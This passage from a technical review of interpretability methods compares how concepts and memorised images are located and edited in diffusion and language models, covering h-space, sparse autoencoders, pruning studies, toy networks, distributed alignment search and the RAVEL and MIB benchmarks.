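That inner layer is the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the network has shrunk the picture furthest. Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed it as a latent space and named it h-space in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022). In the face generator that Haas and colleagues used, the bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, or 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 for the image. A complete h-space code contains one such set for every step.

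At each step, the network predicts the noise ε in the current image x_t. The sampler first uses ε to estimate the finished image,

P = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε)/√α_t,

and then puts back slightly less noise than before:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} P + √(1 − α_{t−1}) ε.

The number α_t is close to 0 for pure noise and reaches 1 for a clean image. Kwon and colleagues add a shift Δh_t to the bottleneck when they compute P, but keep the original ε in the second term. *GeoNaviDiff* sets out the full schedule. The early steps apply the shift, the middle steps denoise normally, and the last steps add a little random noise, which Kwon and colleagues use to improve quality.

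Shifting P alone has a much larger effect than shifting both terms, because the two changes nearly cancel. Suppose α_t is 0.50, α_{t−1} is 0.55, and the shift changes the predicted noise by Δ. The first term then changes by −0.74Δ and the second, if it is shifted too, by +0.67Δ. Together they change the image by −0.07Δ, about a tenth of the effect of shifting P alone. *Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) reports that shifting both terms makes a negligible difference. Haas and colleagues obtained clear edits by shifting both, but found that the asymmetric version made edits stronger. The two reports are compatible if Haas and colleagues used large enough shifts.

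### Does one shift work on different images?

Kwon and colleagues claim that the same shift has the same effect on different images, that larger shifts have larger effects, that the effects of combined shifts add up, and that directions stay consistent across steps. They applied the method to three diffusion model designs, using pictures of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, as well as portraits in art.

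Haas and colleagues tested the idea by swapping the bottleneck activations of two faces at every step while keeping the starting noise and all later noise fixed. The swap exchanged high-level properties such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. The bottleneck therefore specifies only part of the image, and the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck, supply much of the rest. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) uses this division to put the content of one image into another.

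To measure side effects, Haas and colleagues used classifier scores to find directions for five attributes and edited 100 random faces along each, repeating this ten times. They measured the changes with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then corrected each direction by subtracting its overlap with the others, as Shen and colleagues had done for GANs.

| Edit | Change in its own attribute | Largest side effect | Own attribute after correction | Largest side effect after correction |
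|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Three of the five original directions changed another attribute more than their own. The correction helped in every row, but not with every pair of attributes. For example, the glasses direction changed the hat score by 0.14 before the correction and by 0.36 after it. Some of this may come from CLIP, whose scores for different attributes are probably not independent.

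Consistency across steps also depends on what one measures. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that h-space activations for different artists' styles form separate clusters at four noise levels. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) describes activations sampled directly from h-space as noisy and inconsistent from one step to the next, but accepts that a carefully trained direction can still work across steps.

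### Directions found without labels

Haas and colleagues also ran principal component analysis on the bottleneck activations, separately for each step, and joined the first components from all the steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. Some of these directions changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random directions of the same length barely changed the face, and longer ones degraded it. The principal directions were harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, perhaps because those images are less well aligned than the face images.

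Principal components mostly produced changes to the whole face. To find smaller changes, the researchers took a single image and looked for the shifts in the bottleneck that would most change the predicted noise. These shifts opened and closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces. A direction calculated at one step also worked when they applied it at every step.

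Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, move the noisy image x_t itself at chosen steps, using the bottleneck to find the directions that matter. Each direction is specific to one image at one step. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that these directions overlap a good deal between images, and averaged the closest ones into directions meant for every image. The average can fall outside the set of directions available for a particular image, so the overlap doesn't guarantee that one direction works for all of them. The paper also found fewer but stronger directions at early steps than at late ones.

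### Directions in the weights

Another way to control a concept is to change the network's weights, which are shared across all steps. *Concept Sliders* (2023) does this with a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-4 adapter has 8,000 numbers to learn instead of a million.

One version learns from pairs of images, A and B, that differ in the desired property. Training applies the adapter negatively to A and positively to B, and minimises

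‖ε₋(A_t) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(B_t) − ε‖²,

where A_t and B_t are the images with noise ε added, and ε₋ and ε₊ are the noise predictions with the negative and positive adapter. Afterwards, the user scales the adapter up or down like a slider. *FreeSliders* (2025) describes a version that learns from neutral, positive and negative prompts instead. It modifies only attention layers and leaves the original weights in place until a chosen step, which should help to preserve the layout.

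*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prompt without naming a property. It has the model generate a variety of images from the prompt, such as different toys for "toy", and learns sliders for the main ways those images vary.

These methods show that a small change to the weights can be enough to control an attribute, but not that the model held the attribute along that direction before training. For example, an artist can make a slider from custom artwork for a visual contrast the model may never have represented. Because every step uses the weights, we also can't tell from a working slider alone which step or layer matters most.

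### Sparse autoencoders on the denoising network

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used sparse autoencoders to look for directions already used by SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that bring in information from the prompt. They chose the four with the most effect on the image and trained an autoencoder on what each block adds to the activations. The training data came from 1.5 million prompts, with a 16-by-16 grid of vectors for each image, or 384 million vectors per block. The autoencoders they used for their tests have 5,120 features, of which up to 160 are active at each position.

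The researchers switch a feature on by adding its direction to the block's output at chosen positions in the grid, and off by subtracting it. Some models run the network both with and without the prompt and amplify the difference between the two predictions. Adding a feature to both runs largely cancels its effect in these models, so the researchers add it to one run and subtract it from the other.

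In their main test, the researchers generate two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmentation network marks the two animals. The researchers then take the features that are more active on the pig than on the bunny, add them while the model generates the bunny, and subtract some of the bunny's own features. A good edit should match the "pig" prompt without changing the picture more than necessary. They used 296 pairs in nine categories, including changes of object, pose, colour and style.

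They compared the features with two alternatives. The first transfers raw neurons, and each block has 51,200 of these across ten layers. The second copies the block's whole output from one region to the other. For the same amount of change to the picture, edits made with features matched the new prompt better than either alternative in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object, which often just moved elsewhere.

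This is good evidence that the features affect the image, but only moderate evidence that they are better than neurons. Surkov and colleagues note that neurons also produced a good range of edits and that copying the whole output was highly effective. The neurons come from inside the blocks while the features describe the blocks' outputs, so the two differ in location as well as basis. The test often moves many features together, up to 160 in some settings, so it doesn't establish that any one of them controls a single concept.

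The blocks have different roles. One late block had most of the features selected for colour, material, background and style, and another had most of those for objects and poses. An early block influenced the overall composition when the researchers adjusted features by hand, although the test seldom selected its features. The block in the bottleneck had little effect. This may not contradict the work on h-space, because the autoencoder covered only what this one block adds, not everything that passes through the bottleneck, and the models are different. Still, the bottleneck may not be the right place to look for concepts in every U-Net.

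Surkov and colleagues trained the autoencoders on one-step generation, but the features also reconstructed activations well over four steps and over the 20 steps of the original SDXL. The set of active features soon stopped changing much from step to step. This suggests that a concept does not need a new direction at each step, at least in these models.

### Models without a bottleneck

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which has no bottleneck. Surkov and colleagues edited images using features in layer 18 of one such model, FLUX Schnell. *FluxSpace* (2025) edits the outputs of attention layers to make changes ranging from a smile to a new artistic style. *Stable Flow* (2025) tests whole layers by bypassing them one at a time, using 64 prompts and the same random seeds each time. This test can identify layers that matter to the image, but not the concepts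 in them.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the gap between reading a concept in a model and controlling it. They summarise each feature of a diffusion transformer by the image regions that activate it, find the features that best match a text description, and steer with them. One way of choosing features changed the target region more than another did, but was not consistently better at preserving the rest of the picture. The researchers tried several steering strengths and picked the best for each case, so the gains may be smaller for users who must choose a strength in advance.

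A feature that controls a concept can also lie outside the denoising network. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors before denoising begins. Strengthening a feature there changes the vectors that every denoising step receives. Even if the edit works, it doesn't show how the denoising network processes the concept.

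### "Concept neurons" that are single weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, reported that small clusters of "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion v1.4 correspond to particular subjects, such as one person's cat. By "neuron" they mean a single weight in an attention layer, not a coordinate of the activations. They start with a few photographs of the subject and a loss L that falls as the model gets better at generating it. A weight θ qualifies if

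θ · ∂L/∂θ > 0,

which means that moving it slightly towards zero would lower the loss. In practice, they add up this quantity over several steps towards zero and apply a threshold.

They then set the selected weights to zero, which makes the model begin to generate the subject, whereas an ordinary ablation stops a model from producing something. On average, one subject required zeroing 1.32% of the attention weights, and four subjects required 7.01%. For single subjects, the resemblance to the photographs was about the same as with DreamBooth, which retrains the whole network (0.725 versus 0.731 on a CLIP-based scale).

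This surprising result is poor evidence that the subject was in those weights beforehand, because choosing which weights to keep and which to set to zero is a way of training the network on new photographs.

In one layer, the sets of neurons for a cat and a wooden pot shared only 2.42% of their weights. Liu and colleagues also argue from this that different subjects have separate neurons, but any two small sets will share little. Two random sets, each containing 1.32% of the weights, would share about 0.7% of their combined total. When the researchers searched for both subjects together, the resulting set shared only 53.27% of its weights with the two separate sets combined. Both the joint set and the combined sets could generate the cat and the pot, so neither is the only location of these subjects.

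### Can a few neurons hold a memorised photograph?

Diffusion models sometimes copy a training photograph almost exactly when given its original caption. A memorised photograph is much more specific than a concept, but it has the advantage that researchers can check whether the copy has disappeared.

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 captions of memorised images to look for the neurons responsible for memorisation in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which pass information from the prompt to the image. Their method, NeMo, first switches off neurons with unusually high or low activations for a caption, adding more until different random seeds no longer produce nearly the same first denoising step. It then switches these neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and selects only those whose return would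 restore the memorisation.

For exact copies, the median number of selected neurons was four, and for 28 captions a single neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. For images the model copied only in part, the median was 21. Switching off as many as 750 of the selected neurons did not noticeably harm the quality of other images.

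Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded that few or even single neurons are responsible for memorisation, but they think these neurons only trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested whether pruning removes the photographs from the network. Five of the six researchers had also worked on NeMo. They applied NeMo and Wanda, which removes individual weights from other layers. They then adjusted the text embedding (the vectors that represent the caption) for 50 steps to try to make the pruned network reproduce the photograph. An image counted as copied if at least one of ten attempts had a similarity above 0.7.

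| Model | Method | Copied with the original caption | Copied with the adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Wanda | 0% | 53% |

The researchers tested whether the adjusted embedding could itself supply the photograph by applying the same procedure to training images that the model had not memorised. The average similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.48, so the embedding does supply some information, but none of these images passed the threshold. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps. Most of what returned after 50 steps must therefore have remained in the pruned network.

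Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not localised at all. For one photograph, they started from 100 random embeddings, and every one led to a copy after 50 steps. The resulting embeddings were widely scattered, and the activations they produced differed about as much as those for captions of different photographs. The pruning methods also selected different weights for different embeddings.

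The layers that NeMo searches multiply the text embedding by fixed weights, so different embeddings will almost always produce different activations there. This makes the activation result less informative for those layers than it seems. The researchers found similar differences throughout the U-Net, but they measured them only at the first denoising step, so the embeddings could still lead to a common set of activations at later steps.

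To repair the models, they retrained all the weights against adjusted embeddings, which reduced copying to 2% in the first model and 6% in the second without harming image quality. Retraining only low-rank adapters did not work. These results are separate evidence that the cause of copying is spread across many weights, although they don't prove that all the weights had to change.

The two studies agree about what happens with the original caption. Suppose that two different embeddings can start the copying of a photograph, one through neuron A and the other through neuron B, and that later layers then produce the image. Removing A stops the first embedding from working, so a researcher who tries only that embedding will wrongly conclude that A holds the photograph, when A is only part of one route to it. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen,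 Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "local" to refer to the picture instead of the network, for copies of only part of a photograph. Attention at the last denoising step can outline the copied region, but it doesn't identify the weights that store it.

Successful removal therefore shows that a component was necessary for the inputs tested. Claiming that the component holds the content would also require showing that no other input can bring the content back. Failed removal is hard to interpret too, because a photograph that NeMo fails to erase could be spread across the whole network or concentrated in a layer that NeMo never searched.

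## Which tests separate a localised concept from a distributed one?

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand how a layer stores a concept, so when two tests give conflicting results, it is hard to tell which one is misleading. We can avoid this by applying the tests to a layer simple enough to design by hand.

### One concept stored in three ways

Imagine a layer of four neurons and a concept that is present in half of all inputs. The concept adds a fixed pattern to the activations, and each neuron also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Three networks store and read the concept differently:

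- Network A uses the pattern (1,0,0,0) and answers "yes" if neuron 1 is above ½.
- Network B uses (½,½,½,½). It projects the activations onto this direction and answers "yes" if the result is above ½.
- Network C uses (1,1,0,0), which is two copies of A's signal. It answers "yes" if either neuron 1 or neuron 2 is above ½.

A, B and C are each right 97.7% of the time. In C, the extra copy makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, and the two effects cancel. The concept is localised in A, distributed in B, and localised twice in C. The table shows the accuracy each test would give.

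| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single neuron | 97.7% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Best linear probe on all four neurons | 97.7% | 97.7% | 99.8% |
| Best coordinate after a rotation | 84.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Network with its most important neuron set to zero | 50.0% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| Network with the concept's direction set to zero | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Network with all but its best neuron set to zero | 97.7% | 51.1% | 97.7% |

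Matching neurons to labels gives the right answer for A. In B, it produces four detectors. With a firing threshold of ¼, each neuron's IoU with the concept is about 73% (counting inputs instead of pixels), far above Network Dissection's 4% cut-off, though no neuron is as accurate as the network. In C, anyone who records only the best neuron will miss the copy.

In B, a probe scores 84.1% with one neuron, 92.1% with two, 95.8% with three and 97.7% with four, which correctly indicates a distributed concept. In C, it scores 97.7% with one neuron and 99.8% with two, so C looks much like A. The 99.8% is higher than the network's own accuracy because the probe adds the two copies together, which averages out some of the noise, while the network checks them separately. The probe therefore reads the concept in a way that the network doesn't.

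The rotation in the table replaces the neurons with projections onto (½,½,½,½), (½,½,−½,−½), (½,−½,½,−½) and (½,−½,−½,½). This swaps A's and B's patterns, so the best coordinate gets worse in A and better in B. C's pattern remains (1,1,0,0), so the test shows no advantage for C's neurons, although the network reads them one at a time. The rotation tests on real classifiers counted matches over hundreds of concepts, so they show whether neurons do better overall, but not whether a particular concept has its own neuron.

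Removing neuron 1 reduces A's accuracy to chance. In B, removing any one neuron lowers accuracy by only 4.4 points, and more than half of that loss comes from using zero as the replacement value. Fixing the neuron at its average, ¼, gives 95.8% accuracy. But the average isn't always safer. If the concept were present in 60% of inputs, each copy in C would average 0.6, and fixing one copy at that value would make the network output "yes" for every input.

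In C, removing either copy alone has no effect, so someone who removes one neuron at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Removing both reduces the network's performance to chance. A real layer has too many possible groups of neurons to test them all.

Removing the concept's direction reduces all three networks to chance. Leavitt and Morcos proposed comparing this with removing single neurons, but here that comparison would class C as distributed, along with B. We can distinguish the two by keeping one neuron and removing the rest. C still scores 97.7%, while B falls to 51.1%, or to 84.1% if we fix the other neurons at their averages.

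### Copying a concept between inputs

An ablation can force a neuron to a value it never takes. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses values from another real input instead. We run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, replace some of the base's activations with the source's, and compute the rest of the network from there. If the copied activations carry the concept, the network should respond as if the base had the source's value for that concept and were otherwise unchanged.

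The next table shows how often the network gives the source's correct answer when the base and source differ in the concept.

| Copied part | Source has the concept, base does not | Base has the concept, source does not |
|---|---|---|
| A: neuron 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| B: any one neuron | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| B: the projection onto (½,½,½,½) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| C: one copy | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| C: both copies | 99.9% | 95.5% |

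Copying single neurons' activations distinguishes all three networks if we try to switch the concept both on and off. In C, one duplicate neuron can switch the concept on but not off, because the other still signals that the concept is present. If we had only switched the concept on, C would have looked like A.

These networks have only one concept, so the example can't test whether an intervention affects other concepts. In a real network, we would also have to check outputs that depend on other concepts. If copying "striped" from one photograph to another also changes a classifier's output for the background, the copied part is not specific to stripes.

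### Learning which subspace to copy

For network B, interchange interventions work well only if we already know which direction to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions.

The user first writes a simple program that performs the same task as the network and has a named variable for the concept. The user also chooses a layer and the number of dimensions, k, to copy. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates both activation vectors with a matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates back. With k = 1 and a direction v of length one, the new activations are

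b + (v · s − v · b)v,

where b is the base's activation vector and s is the source's. The program predicts what the answer should be after its own variable has been swapped in the same way. Training adjusts R to make the network's answers match these predictions, but never changes the network. The share of swaps for which they match is the interchange accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (0,1) give activations of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1,1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If neuron 1 held the first input, copying its activation from (1,1) to (0,1) should produce "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". If we undo the rotation before copying, the first coordinate is the first input. Copying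 it changes (0,1) to (1,1), and the network outputs "true".

They then trained a small network with ReLUs to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, in that both pairs match or neither does. The program has a variable for each pair, recording whether its two objects match. In the first layer, DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, where chance is about 50%. A search through groups of adjacent neurons reached 60%, and the set of neurons closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%. The search evidently missed better sets, since the closest set outperformed it, so some other set of neurons might score above 73%. They also measured these accuracies on the same data they used to train the rotation.

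A subspace can score highly even when researchers have misidentified the variable it encodes. In BERT, a language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation could split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, so the network had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The subspace for matching pairs in the small network did not split this way.

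DAS can also succeed by searching a very large space. When Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks, it failed in small ones, but accuracy rose once the layer was far wider than the input. A fair test should therefore compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same width.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the "what-then-where" methods, which start from a proposed algorithm and then look for it in the network, so DAS can't reveal a concept that nobody has proposed. The user also has to find the right number of dimensions by trial and error, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version, Boundless DAS, that learns this number.

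The swap also uses directions at right angles to each other, but the network may not represent its concepts that way. In the earlier two-neuron layer, "tree" adds (1,0) and "striped" adds (1,1). Suppose the base shows only stripes, at (1,1), and the source shows only a tree, at (1,0). Replacing the base's projection onto the striped direction with the source's moves the base to (½,½), which removes only half of the stripes.

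### Can a subspace work by waking a dormant pathway?

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that swapping activations in a subspace can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. This can happen when the subspace combines two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies between inputs but would affect the output if it did.

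In their example, a network turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, which always equals x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant, and neuron 3 carries the signal. The test uses a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, and replaces the base's projection onto (1,1,0)/√2 with the source's. This direction excludes neuron 3. The base's activations change from (1,0,1) to (3,2,1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output now matches the source's, but only because the swap activates neuron 2, which is zero for every real input.

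Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The model normally fills in "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, searching the hidden activations of one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. They then repeated each swap without the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of the next weights.

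| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for "Mary" | Answers that changed to "John" |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

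A reduction of 100% means that the preference disappears on average. In the hidden layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero, and copying the entire layer did not produce the effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the hidden-layer direction worked by activating a dormant pathway, while the model does use the direction in the residual stream.

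Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can also reject a direction everyone accepts. In the three-number example, they remove the ignored part from neuron 3, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 fails the check.

The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remainder to length one. With rescaling, the output is 5 and neuron 3 passes, but so does the suspect direction, (1,1,0)/√2, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the suspect direction gives 2.6 and does better than neuron 3. The check therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this example with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's conclusion, if not its exact calculation. The example doesn't show that the check fails in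 GPT-2, where a layer outputs hundreds of numbers instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% a failure to find anything, since the model completes about 92% of the sentences correctly. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half without changing any answers, for instance if the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it can't change the answer alone. On either view, the experiment gives no reason to think that layer holds the name's position.

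In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair may work only for that pair, so researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on others. The criticism is sound, and it applies equally to reports of success with DAS.

The remaining dispute is partly about terms. Wu and colleagues see the dormant pathways as facts about distributed representations rather than illusions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the three neurons can make the suspect direction play the role of neuron 3. They argue that the same rotation in a real language model would have to mix separate components. Either way, a successful swap shows that a subspace can control an answer, but more evidence is needed to show that the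 network normally uses it. As of November 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) still treated the unnatural activations that such interventions can create as a problem to solve.

### Comparing neurons, features and learned subspaces

Two benchmarks compare these methods on the same tasks, but both use language models. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can isolate one property of a city, person, verb, object or occupation in Llama2-7B. For example, the model normally completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". If researchers replace the part of its activations that supposedly holds the continent with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo, the answer should change to "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

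The Cause score is the share of answers that change as they should, and the Iso score is the share of answers about other properties that stay the same. The overall score averages the two. This penalises methods that copy everything, because they would change the language as well as the continent.

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on four newer or smaller language models, using several tasks, including a version of RAVEL. The table shows some of the results. The MIB figures are interchange accuracies averaged over layers.

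| What is copied | RAVEL: all properties, new entities (Llama2-7B) | MIB: a city's continent (Gemma-2) | MIB: position of the right answer in a science quiz (Gemma-2) | MIB: the carried 1 in addition (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5% | 48% | 43% | 35% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 63% | 64% | 37% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 64% | 54% | 38% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 66% | 63% | 47% |
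| Subspace learned by DAS | 56.5% | 75% | 76% | 54% |

DAS did best in all four columns, and selected neurons usually did at least as well as SAE features or principal components. The RAVEL comparison is somewhat unfair to SAE features and principal components, because Huang and colleagues chose them with a probe but chose neurons by how well swapping them worked. Mueller and colleagues removed this difference by using interventions to select all three, and SAE features still did no better than neurons.

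The most relevant comparison is between DAS and neurons. Both methods learn from interventions, but DAS can use any directions, while the neuron method must choose among the existing axes. DAS does better, which suggests that these variables are at least partly distributed. But both benchmarks mostly test the residual stream, and Mueller and colleagues call any coordinate a "neuron", whether or not it has an activation function. Neurons might do better in a classifier's ReLU layer, which has a stronger privileged basis.

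Averaging over layers also changes which method scores higher. For the quiz's answer itself, DAS averaged 88% in Gemma-2 and selected neurons averaged 82%, but in the best layer neurons scored 99% and DAS 94%. Copying the whole vector scored 100% in that layer, so a method can do well at one layer without isolating anything.

DAS can do better if its training also penalises changes to other properties. In RAVEL, this raised its score from 56.5% to 60.1% for new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% for new sentences. It still could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Every supervised method had trouble with these pairs, so the model may not store them separately.

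In late 2025, a shared task invited researchers to improve on MIB's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from methods that use low-dimensional and non-linear projections, though only one team entered this part of the task. Non-linear methods might find concepts that don't lie in a flat subspace, but they also have more ways to fit the data by chance, so a comparison with an untrained network is more important.

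These rankings may not hold for image models. In the closest image experiment described earlier, by Surkov and colleagues, SAE features usually did better than neurons, but the experiment did not include principal components or learned subspaces. A closer equivalent of RAVEL could use pairs of pictures that differ in one known property, such as Pahde and colleagues' photographs with and without timestamps. It would measure both whether a swap changes that property and whether it leaves the others unchanged.

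### What each test can establish

| Test | What a positive result shows | What it cannot show | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a neuron to a concept | The neuron tends to be active when the concept is present | That no other neuron matches, or that the network uses this one | Weak activations as well as strong ones, and a score that falls when the label is too broad or too narrow |
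| Probing with a few neurons | These neurons are enough to read the concept | How many neurons carry the concept, or whether the network reads them | New inputs, shuffled labels, and examples that separate the concept from things that often accompany it |
| Rotating the layer | Neurons match concepts better than arbitrary axes do | Whether a particular concept has its own neuron | Several random rotations, and a direction fitted to the concept |
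| Removing one neuron | The network needs this neuron for some of the inputs tested | That the neuron is sufficient, or carries only this concept | Removal of random neurons, more than one replacement value, and separate results for each class |
| Removing a group or a direction | The network needs something in it | Whether the neurons work together or hold separate copies | Keeping one neuron at a time, and random groups or directions of the same size |
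| Interchange intervention | The copied part can transfer the concept's effect | That the concept is nowhere else | Copying in both directions, and questions about other concepts |
| Distributed alignment search | Some subspace of the chosen size can control the concept's effect | That the network normally uses it, or that the concept has the right name | Separate test inputs, an untrained network of the same width, a swap of the whole component, and a search for simpler variables inside the subspace |
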